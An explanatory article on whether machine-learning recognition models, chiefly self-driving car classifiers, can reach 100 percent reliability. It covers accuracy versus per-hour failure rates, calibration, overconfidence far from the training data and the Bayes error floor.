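# Can machine learning models reach 100 percent reliability?

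## What would 100 percent reliability mean for a recognition model?

A recognition model is a computer program that identifies the kind of thing an image, a sound recording or some other input contains. Phones use such models to sort photographs, hospitals use them to look for tumours in scans, and self-driving cars use them to identify what else is on the road. Nearly all current models are built with machine learning. Engineers collect many examples with the right answers attached and run an algorithm that fits the model to them, instead of writing rules for telling a truck from a bus.

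Deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) cut the error rate on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs long used to compare models, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Whether engineers can remove the remaining errors is hard to answer, partly because people who argue about it often mean different things by "100 percent". The term can describe a model's test score, its behaviour in daily use, its behaviour on any possible input, or the record of the whole machine that uses it. A model can get a perfect test score and still fall short of 100 percent in the other three senses.

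### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a car's camera uses a classifier with five labels: car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian and other. Even when a horse is clearly visible, the model can at best label it "other", because "horse" is not one of the labels.

Suppose a team has 100,000 pictures of road objects, each with a label from a human annotator. The team sets aside 10,000 and trains the model on the other 90,000, the training set. The model contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each training picture, it computes five raw scores, one per label, converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax, and outputs the label with the highest probability. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the annotator's label, calculates which direction to shift each weight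 to raise that label's score, and makes a small shift. It then repeats the process with the next pictures. After many passes through the training set, the model labels most of the training pictures correctly.

That alone proves little, because a model can memorise the pictures it was trained on. In the extreme case, a program could store all 90,000 pictures with their labels and output "car" for anything else. It would label the whole training set correctly but would be useless on the road. So the team measures the model on the test set, the 10,000 pictures held back from training. The model's accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly, so 9,990 right out of 10,000 is 99.9 percent.

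NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, says developers should pair every accuracy figure with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the conditions in which the model is expected to be used. An accuracy of 99.9 percent measured on sunny suburban streets applies only to those conditions.

### Four things "100 percent" can mean

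Now suppose the camera model gets all 10,000 test pictures right. It has reached 100 percent reliability in the most modest sense, but the result covers only those pictures.

A much stronger claim is that the model has zero probability of error on the inputs it meets in use. If D is the mix of objects, weather, light and angles that the car will encounter, f(x) is the model's label for an input x, and y is the right label, the claim is that P(f(x) ≠ y) = 0 when x comes from D. A perfect test score does not establish this. A model that mislabels one object in 10,000 on average still has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent, chance of making no errors on 10,000 randomly drawn test pictures. Objects that are individually rare, such as horse-drawn carts, may not appear in those pictures at all. Such cases are collectively called the long tail.

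That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test pictures are a random draw from D. If the team took all of them in Arizona in summer and the car is then used in Norway in winter, the pictures don't represent the conditions the car will be driven in. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it is well documented in medicine. The National Academies describe models that were trained on images from particular MRI scanners and were less accurate on images from other machines, although the patients' anatomy was presumably no different.

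A stricter standard would require the right label on every possible input, including those no car will ever meet. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its three colours, can take 256^150,528 different forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Most of these are coloured static, which the model could correctly label "other". The harder inputs are close to ordinary pictures but hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic. In a 2018 experiment that the National Academies recount, researchers put specially designed stickers on stop signs, and the model under test classified the signs as speed limit signs. A model could have made almost no errors in daily use and still failed on those signs. Once somebody puts such stickers up in a real street, the signs belong to D, and the error rate in use rises even though the model has not changed. Most users do not need correctness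 on every possible input if nobody is trying to fool the system, but the requirement seems more reasonable if somebody is.

People who ride in a car care most that the whole system never fails. The camera model is one part of that system, which also includes a lens that gets dirty, a computer that can overheat, software that follows each object from frame to frame and predicts where it will go, more software that chooses a speed, and the brakes. The system can fail even with a perfect classifier, because a correct label that arrives half a second late can lead to a crash. But some classifier mistakes don't cause a failure. Labeling a truck as a car counts as an error on the test, but the vehicle will normally brake for either, so the system can get through a day without failing even if the classifier makes hundreds of mistakes.

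A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that an outcome depends on more than the label a model assigns. An automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies' account of the federal investigation, the perception system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. All of those labels meant that something was in the road, and a different design might have slowed down for anything in the way, however it was labeled.

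The engineering definition of reliability fits this last sense. NIST, following an international standard, calls an item reliable if it can perform as required, without failing, for a given time under given conditions. Engineers usually express this as R(t), the probability that a system runs for a time t without failure. If failures arrive at a constant average rate λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt). A car that fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and drives 300 hours a year, has about a 97 percent chance of a year without failure. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 30 failures a year. Reliability of 100 percent over every period requires λ to be exactly zero.

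The definition of reliability includes a time period and what counts as a failure, but an accuracy figure alone specifies neither. An accuracy test gives the same weight to a truck labelled "car" and a pedestrian labelled "other", while NIST asks developers in its guidance to consider that some failures do more harm than others.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three, and 99.9999 percent is six. Each additional nine means ten times fewer errors. This shorthand omits the unit, such as per decision or per hour, which matters a great deal when a model makes many decisions a second.

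If the camera delivers 30 images a second and exactly one object is always in view, the model makes 108,000 decisions an hour.

| Accuracy per image | Nines | Average errors per hour | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 1,080 | 3.3 seconds |
| 99.9% | three | 108 | 33 seconds |
| 99.99% | four | 10.8 | 5.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | five | 1.08 | 56 minutes |
| 99.9999% | six | 0.108 | 9.3 hours |

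A model with three nines of reliability per image errs about every half minute, while a system with three nines per hour fails about once in 1,000 hours. With ten objects in view, as on a quiet city street, the model errs ten times as often.

Not all of those errors are near misses, though, because errors bunch together, which the averages in the table don't show. Successive video frames are not independent the way coin tosses are. At 100 km/h a car moves less than a metre from one frame to the next, so the truck ahead, the light and the viewing angle hardly change, and whatever misled the model is probably still there a thirtieth of a second later.

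A model that makes 108 errors in an hour has the same accuracy per image, 99.9 percent, whether the errors are scattered or consecutive, but the danger differs. If they fall on single frames scattered through the hour, the tracking software can correct each one by majority vote with the frames on either side. Voting doesn't help if the model labels an overturned truck "other" for 108 frames in a row, because the neighbouring frames are wrong too. Only the errors about the truck are likely to hurt anyone, since they last 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 100 metres.

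Treating video frames as independent makes reliability estimates far too optimistic. If frames were independent, a model with 99.9 percent accuracy would get 30 in a row wrong with a probability of 10^−90, effectively never. When the frames are nearly identical, the chance of getting all 30 wrong can be close to the chance of getting the first one wrong. For the same reason, 10,000 frames from a handful of videos test a model much less thoroughly than 10,000 unrelated pictures.

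Similar frames do not guarantee similar labels either. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two datasets from video, with 57,897 images in 3,139 sets that looked alike to human experts. The small natural changes within sets lowered the median accuracy of the classifiers they tested by 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. Those models are several generations old, so the size of the drop may not hold for current ones. Still, a correct label on one frame was weaker evidence about the next than a person comparing the two would have guessed. An engineer who wants a reliability figure per hour therefore has to measure whole stretches of driving, because multiplying a per-image figure will not give the right answer.

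The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, already counts events rather than individual frames. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report specified kinds of crash if the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. At 30 images a second, those 30 seconds contain 900 frames, which the order treats as part of a single event.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

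How much a recognition error matters also depends on who is supposed to catch it. For cars, the usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: a Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but the human must keep watching the road. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task while engaged, and NHTSA and SAE International call it an automated driving system. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so it needs no such person. A Level 5 system can do this too, and it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a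 Russian newspaper's reference sheet, gives Waymo's driverless taxis as an example of Level 4 and lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. This domain supplies the "given conditions" in the definition of reliability, and a manufacturer can make the problem easier by narrowing them. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have run for decades at Level 4, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. A recognition model for such a shuttle would have very little to recognise. But a narrow domain also makes a system less useful. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) recounts that, until a recent rise in the speed limits, the Level 3 systems on sale in Germany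 worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. BMW is now discontinuing its system in the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. S&P Global also blames high cost and weak demand.

A driving automation level describes how the work of driving is divided between human and machine. SAE International states that the level does not rate how well a system performs, so a Level 4 car may be better or worse at spotting cyclists than a Level 2 car. Even a Level 5 car may not complete every trip, because it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, as a sensible human driver would.

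## Does giving a probability rule out certainty?

The definitions so far leave open whether a classifier could ever have zero probability of error in use. Giving probabilities does not by itself rule this out. Given a clear picture of a truck, nearly every modern classifier outputs something like "truck, 97 percent" and never "truck, 100 percent". People often argue that a classifier that is never certain must sometimes be wrong, but that follows only if its probabilities match how often it is right, and in real models they match only roughly.

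### From raw scores to probabilities

Engineers call a classifier's raw scores logits. A logit can be any finite number, positive or negative. If there are K labels and z_k is the logit of label k, softmax gives that label the probability

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the camera model with five labels computes logits of 6 for truck, 2 for car, 1 for other, 0 for pedestrian and −1 for bicycle from a picture of a truck. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4, which add up to 414.9. Dividing each by the total gives 97.2 percent for truck, 1.8 for car, 0.7 for other, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for bicycle. The highest probability, 97.2 percent, is the model's confidence.

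Because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every other option adds something to the total, and the top-scoring option's probability stays below one. This follows from the formula alone, so it holds even for a model with perfect training data and a trivially easy task.

With only two labels, the probability depends only on the gap g between the two logits: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives about 0.99995. A gap of 17 gives 0.99999996, which is close enough to 1 for the computer's rounding to matter. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so adding a much smaller number to 1 leaves exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that standard software loses the term e^(−g) once the gap passes about 16.6, and the probability then comes out as exactly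 1.0. The threshold is 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. The true probability at a gap of 5.5 is about 0.996, so bf16 can give "1.0" when the formula still leaves about one chance in 250 of the other label.

Rounding can also harm training. Once the probability of the right label rounds to 1, the training algorithm stops adjusting that label's logit but keeps adjusting the others. Barron and colleagues trained a small network on an arithmetic task and saw its test accuracy fall from 61 to 23 percent when the gap reached the 32-bit threshold. With a corrected formula, the same network's accuracy rose to 85 percent. A printed 1.0 therefore doesn't prove certainty and is sometimes the result of a bug.

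### Why a probability below one does not imply an error

A classifier outputs the label with the highest logit. If it gives a picture a probability of 97.2 percent for "truck" and 1.8 percent for "car", it labels that picture "truck" every time, not "car" 1.8 percent of the time. Whether the label is right depends only on which logit is highest.

A model can be right every time at modest confidence. For example, a model that only has to tell white squares from black squares might always give the right answer a logit 1.39 higher than the wrong one. Its confidence would be 80 percent on every square, and it would never make a mistake. A model can also be very confident in a wrong answer. One that has learned to recognise trucks by their upright outline might label an overturned truck "other" with a logit gap of 7, which is a confidence of 99.9 percent.

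An engineer can also easily change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Halving all five logits in the truck example keeps "truck" in first place but lowers the confidence from 97.2 to 77 percent. Doubling the original logits raises it to 99.96 percent. If the engineer makes either change for every picture, all the labels stay the same, so the model makes the same mistakes as before, if it made any. We therefore can't tell from a confidence below 100 percent alone whether the model makes mistakes.

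### The version of the argument that holds

The argument can be repaired with a premise about calibration, the agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the model's label, Y the right label and P̂ the confidence. Of all the answers given at 90 percent confidence, 90 percent must be right, and likewise at every other level.

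Averaging both sides over all inputs gives P(Ŷ = Y) = E[P̂], so a calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence. Suppose a calibrated model labels 10,000 pictures, 6,000 at 99.9 percent confidence, 3,000 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 90 percent. The expected number of errors is 6 + 30 + 100 = 136, and both the average confidence and the expected accuracy are 98.64 percent. If a calibrated model's confidence is below one on every input, as a softmax classifier's is, then its average confidence and its accuracy are also below one, so it must sometimes make errors.

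That argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. Guo and colleagues note that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, so the premise is never exactly true of a real model. A softmax classifier that never erred would violate it by being slightly underconfident (right more often than its confidence implies), which would not be a problem. The argument also sets no minimum error rate. If a calibrated two-label model had a gap of 17 on every frame, it would make one error in 24 million decisions, or one in about 224 hours at 30 decisions a second. With a gap of 37, it would make one error in about 12 million years, which is far more reliable than any car needs to be.

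Calibrated confidence reflects how often a model is wrong, but not why. The model may misclassify an object because the picture is too blurred to identify it, or because it has learned too little about that kind of object. The first cause is a source of Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If 70 percent of road objects are cars, a program that outputs "car, 70 percent" for every object is perfectly calibrated, even though it labels every pedestrian a car.

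### Measuring and adjusting calibration

Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set contains few answers at any exact value. Engineers sort the test answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it.

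The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 answers have an average confidence of 99 percent but an accuracy of 97 percent, another 2,000 have 90 and 85 percent, and the last 1,000 have 60 percent for both. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.024. It depends on how many bins the engineer chooses, and according to *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on better ways to estimate calibration error, it tends to come out too high.

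The ECE has a worse defect for questions about extreme reliability. Suppose a model labels every picture with 99.99 percent confidence and gets 99.9 percent right. It makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, but its ECE is only 0.0009, which would look excellent in a published comparison.

The most popular way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature. Halving the logits in the truck example was the same as setting T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. To choose T, engineers take labelled pictures that the model was not trained on and find the value that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the right label). Confident mistakes raise this average sharply.

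Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment to the logits that never changes a label. They also show that if the model makes no mistakes on the pictures used to set the temperature, T, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T shrinks. The best temperature is then in effect zero, and the procedure pushes confidence towards 100 percent on everything. This is justified if the task has one right answer for every input and the model has learned it perfectly. But Mattei and Loureiro think it more realistic that the set was too small to contain a mistake, so the procedure makes the model overconfident. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below 1.

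### Measurements from 2017 to 2026

Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. They compared a five-layer network designed in the 1990s with a 110-layer ResNet, then a leading type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images of 100 kinds of object. The older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Across most of the image and text datasets they tried, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 4 and 10 percent.

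Guo and colleagues explain that training continues after a network already labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly. Its accuracy on those pictures can barely improve, but the algorithm can still reduce the cross-entropy by raising the confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent during this phase while the cross-entropy on test pictures got worse, because the network's probabilities became less reliable even as it labeled more pictures correctly. Greater depth, greater width and some newer training practices were associated with poorer calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these caused it.

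That result no longer describes every neural network, though it is still widely quoted as if it did. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image classifiers and found that they tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities suggest. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2 percent of the pictures correctly with an ECE of 0.094. If all of that calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77 percent.

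| Classifier | Test pictures | Measured by | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The two teams set their bins differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The drop after temperature scaling is large in three of the four rows, and the scaling does not reduce accuracy.

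However, these figures come from test pictures similar to the ones used to set the temperature. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the pictures with effects such as blur, fog and noise, the benefit shrank, and under the heaviest corruption it reversed. For a model called EVA, temperature scaling made the ECE worse by 0.034 at the highest of five severity levels. The uncorrected newer models became better calibrated as the pictures got worse, because their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which offset some of their original underconfidence. Medical images followed the older pattern, in which calibration error rises with classification error. An engineer therefore can't assume that a temperature setting chosen on pictures from Arizona will work on pictures from Norway.

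Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are often much worse calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports ECEs from about 0.17 to 0.58 for four such models on a hard set of exam-style questions, when the models answered directly and their confidence was the probability of the answer they produced. Having a model reason step by step first usually raised the ECE. On one set of mathematical problems, it rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by how often repeated attempts agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all sixteen comparisons. The same model can be well or badly calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured.

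A model's calibration error can also be much larger on some kinds of cases than on average. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) covers 13,077 yes-or-no cases about whether two people discussing a pair of maps had reached a shared understanding. With both maps available, a Qwen model had an average confidence of 91 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. The ECE was 0.09 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.40 when it was "no". Part of this difference comes from the method, because grouping cases by the right answer puts all the wrong "yes" answers in the "no" group. Still, a user who knew only the average would not know that confident mistakes were much more likely in "no" cases.

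Training can also reduce the ECE of the confidence a model states in words. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), one training method cut it from 0.432 to 0.116 in a smaller model and from 0.402 to 0.081 in a larger one. A separate score for how much the stated confidence depended on the model's own reasoning stayed near zero, then turned slightly negative. The models' confidence became about right on average but no more sensitive to the particular case, which is what a driver or doctor would want it to reflect.

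### High confidence far from the training data

All of these measurements were made on collected and labelled pictures. A model ought to have low confidence when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the training data represents. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks instead has high confidence if the input is extreme enough.

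A ReLU network is built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by an ever larger factor α moves it across only finitely many boundaries, so it eventually stays in a single region. There each logit changes at a steady rate as α grows, so the fastest-growing logit eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin.

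If the two leading logits are 3α and α + 4, the gap between them is 2α − 4. The gap reaches 10 at α = 7, which gives a confidence of about 0.99995 if there are no other labels. At α = 10.5 the gap reaches 17 and 32-bit software prints a confidence of 1.0, although nothing in the training data supports the answer. Temperature scaling only raises the α at which this happens. With T = 2, the scaled gap reaches 10 at α = 12.

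The theorem applies only to networks built from parts that keep the straight-line structure, such as ReLU units, convolutions and the common kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two labels have logits that change in exactly the same way within a region, a condition that an ordinarily trained network is very unlikely to violate. The result holds for all but a negligible set of directions, and it needs inputs that can grow without limit.

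Softmax itself does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, in which each logit depends on the distance to stored training examples, also uses softmax but approaches equal probabilities for all labels far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) later showed that replacing the fixed weights of a ReLU network's last layer with a probability distribution over weights limits its confidence far from the data. However, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, found that such networks could still be overconfident there and needed a further addition to become fully uncertain.

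Many current networks also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network and breaks the straight-line structure. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within bounds, however extreme the input. The proof covers idealised, infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers rather than labels. Bounded logits can also still give high confidence, since logits between −10 and 10 can differ by as much as 20.

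Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to camera pictures, because pixel values have a maximum and can't grow without limit. They therefore ran experiments, training a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95 percent on test pictures of those ten kinds. It was 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its labels could be right, and 83 percent on smoothed random noise.

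They then trained the network to give all ten labels equal probability on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. On ordinary noise, its average confidence fell to 10 percent, the lowest possible with ten labels. On house numbers, it fell to 26 percent. The error rate on normal pictures did not rise. But on CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs of other kinds of object, average confidence stayed at 76 percent. A horse-drawn cart in front of a car's camera resembles those photographs far more than noise, so a system that declines a case only when confidence is low could label the cart instead of declining it.

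## When is some error unavoidable for any model?

Some pictures do not contain enough information to determine the right label. Suppose a car's camera captures a grey shape in fog, and of every 100 objects that would produce exactly this picture, 70 are trucks and 30 are cars. A classifier that always answers "truck" gets 30 of them wrong, one that always answers "car" gets 70 wrong, and one that picks at random in the same 70/30 proportion gets 42 wrong on average. More training cannot reduce the errors below 30, because the model receives the same picture all 100 times.

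### The lowest possible error rate

The Bayes error extends this reasoning to everything a classifier meets in use:

R* = E[1 − max_y P(y|x)]

Here x is an input, such as one camera picture, and y is a possible label. P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label when the input is x. For the foggy picture, it is 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "car". These are the true probabilities, and a model's softmax output may be very different. max_y P(y|x) is the largest of them, 0.7, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that even the most probable label is wrong. E is the average over all the inputs in D, the mix of objects and conditions the car encounters. A classifier that always gave the most probable label would have an error rate of R*, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

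If 2 percent of all pictures are as ambiguous as the foggy one and the rest are perfectly clear, then R* = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Doubling the training set would not improve a model that is already 99.4 percent accurate.

R* is an average over future pictures, so a model can still get a perfect score on one test set. In a set of 10,000 pictures, each of the 200 ambiguous ones has one fixed label, and a model could match all 200 by luck or by having memorised them. On the next 10,000 pictures, it would still make about 60 errors at best.

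### Too little information or too little training

A classifier may give "truck" a probability of only 70 percent for two different reasons. Fog may make the picture ambiguous to anyone, or the training data may have included too few similar examples, which is the likely cause if the picture shows an overturned truck in clear daylight. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty in the data, and the second epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty in the model. More training examples reduce only the epistemic kind. If a model errs on 2 percent of pictures and the unavoidable error rate, R*, is 0.6 percent, the other 1.4 percentage points come from imperfect training, often on rare kinds of object.

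Two labels per picture, from different people, can show whether a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguous pictures or from something the model has not learned. One label per picture is not enough. For example, a model might give 50 percent "truck" and 50 percent "car" to every picture in a group. Two people who label each picture independently will disagree about half the time if the pictures are that ambiguous, but will nearly always agree if the pictures are clear and the model has not learned the difference. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses repeated human labels to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately for a ResNet trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

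Disagreement between models differs from disagreement between people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) measures both, and calls it predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give different answers. When models disagree about a picture that every person labels the same way, the picture is probably not the cause.

### Changing the floor

The Bayes error, often described as a limit on machine learning, depends only on the inputs and labels, and engineers can change both.

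Suppose the car also carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and the outline it measures settles half of the foggy cases. Only 1 percent of the inputs are then ambiguous, and R* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 percent. An extra sensor can never raise R*, because a classifier could always ignore it. (A real model might still get worse with the extra sensor, if the team trained it badly.)

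A few more video frames can help in the same way. Suppose trucks and cars are equally common in the fog, and each frame indicates the right label 70 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong 16 percent of the time instead of 30, which would lower R* to about 0.33 percent. Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller. But the car is also getting closer to the object, and the picture may be clear well before the car has to brake.

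Changing the labels can lower R* even more. If the team merges "car" and "truck" into "motor vehicle", the foggy picture has only one possible label, so R* in this example drops to zero even though the camera and fog haven't changed. The merged label may be good enough for deciding when to brake.

For some tasks, R* is zero because the input determines the answer. Examples are telling a white square from a black one and deciding whether a clearly printed number is even. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) note in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the Bayes error is zero whenever the classes are completely separable. They expect it to be low for natural photographs and higher for medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label.

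100 percent reliability is therefore impossible in principle for some tasks, but not for all. It is impossible for the foggy camera with separate labels for cars and trucks, whether a model or a human expert is judging the picture. Where the input fixes the answer, the Bayes error is zero, so a model could in principle make no mistakes, although training may still fail to produce such a model. Driving probably lies between these cases. Cameras and lidar together very likely record something ambiguous at times, so R* is probably above zero for a car, but the formula sets no minimum. R* could be one error in a thousand decisions or one in a trillion, and somebody would have to measure it to find out.

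### Estimating the floor from human labels

Measuring R* is difficult because nobody knows P(y|x) for real pictures. One approach is to ask many people to label the same picture and use their votes to estimate P(y|x). CIFAR-10H contains such votes for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that it has 511,400 labels, or about 50 per picture, and that on average 95.44 percent of the votes went to the most popular label. Putting the votes directly into the formula gives an R* of 4.56 percent.

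That cannot be the lowest possible error rate for CIFAR-10 as researchers normally score it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports 97.3 percent accuracy, a 2.7 percent error rate, for an ordinary ResNet-50 that was not trained to set a record.

Ishida and colleagues found the same contradiction and identified its cause. They merged the ten labels into two, which simplifies the formula, and did this in four different ways. One way separated things found on land from things found in water or the sky. If a share c of the voters chose the first label, the picture contributes the smaller of c and 1 − c, and the estimate of R* is the average contribution. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image classifier, had a lower error rate than the supposed minimum.

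They first suspected that the model had in effect seen the test pictures before, since some CIFAR-10 test pictures are near-copies of training pictures. They tested the model on a version of the test set without the near-copies, and then on entirely new pictures. The error rate rose, especially on the new pictures, but stayed below the estimated floor.

The better explanation was that the two sets of labels were made differently. The CIFAR-10 pictures came from web searches for words such as "frog" and were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels only afterwards. The CIFAR-10H voters saw only the shrunken versions, which are much harder to identify. Their votes therefore give the floor for guessing what another person would call a tiny blurred picture, and that floor is higher than the one for the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from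 the votes, its error rate was about equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it. They also collected new votes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The estimated floor there was 3.48 percent, and a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 3.85 percent. By this measure the best classifiers have almost no room left to improve, but this applies only to predicting the votes.

Having few voters can also make the estimate too low. If a picture is a 50/50 case and only two people label it, they will agree half the time, and the picture will look clear. The average estimate for such pictures is then 25 percent instead of 50. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this effect can lower the average estimate but never raise it, and calculates how large the bias can be. For CIFAR-10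 with two possible labels and 50 votes per picture, the earlier formula allowed a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because R* cannot exceed 50 percent with two labels. The paper's formula reduces the maximum to 0.276 points, which is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate of 0.05 percent on the task.

Ushio and colleagues also offer a correction for cases where the voters saw harder pictures than the original labelers did. The method sorts the pictures by their share of votes, then adjusts the shares to fit the original labels while keeping the order. Suppose 80 percent of voters chose "animal" for each of 200 pictures, and 198 of those pictures were originally labeled "animal." The method replaces 80 percent with about 99 percent, so each picture counts as about 1 percent error in the estimate instead of 20 percent. On CIFAR-10, the corrected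 estimates were far lower than the raw ones and much more plausible given the Vision Transformer's error rate.

The method works only if there are two labels and the votes rank the pictures in roughly the right order. Calibration alone is not enough, because assigning 50 percent to every picture can be perfectly calibrated but would put R* at 50 percent even if every picture were clear. Some calibration procedures failed in practice, including one that sorted Fashion-MNIST pictures into 25 groups and estimated a floor well above the error rate of an existing ResNet.

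Because the lowest possible error rate, R*, is unknown, Ushio and colleagues could check their estimates of it only indirectly. They replaced a known share ρ of the labels with coin flips, which changes the lowest possible error rate to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R*, and tested whether their estimates rose accordingly. The order-preserving method was among the best on most datasets.

An older approach uses ordinary labelled examples instead of votes. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the Bayes error, R*, a result that *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) builds on. If such a classifier erred on 2 percent of inputs with unlimited data, R* would be at least 1 percent.

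*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested how well several methods estimate the error floor from finite datasets, using artificial data for which the true floor could be calculated. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate, but it needed at least 1,000 examples per class to keep its 95 percent range narrower than five percentage points. It needed 2,500 when each input had only four numbers, and a small colour photograph has 150,528. A range five points wide also could not distinguish a floor of 0.6 percent from zero.

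### Wrong labels in the test set

All of these estimates treat the dataset's labels as the truth. But annotators make mistakes, and when a test label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. If annotators mislabel 5 percent of clear pictures at random, no model can predict their labels with an error rate much below 5 percent, even if it identifies every object correctly.

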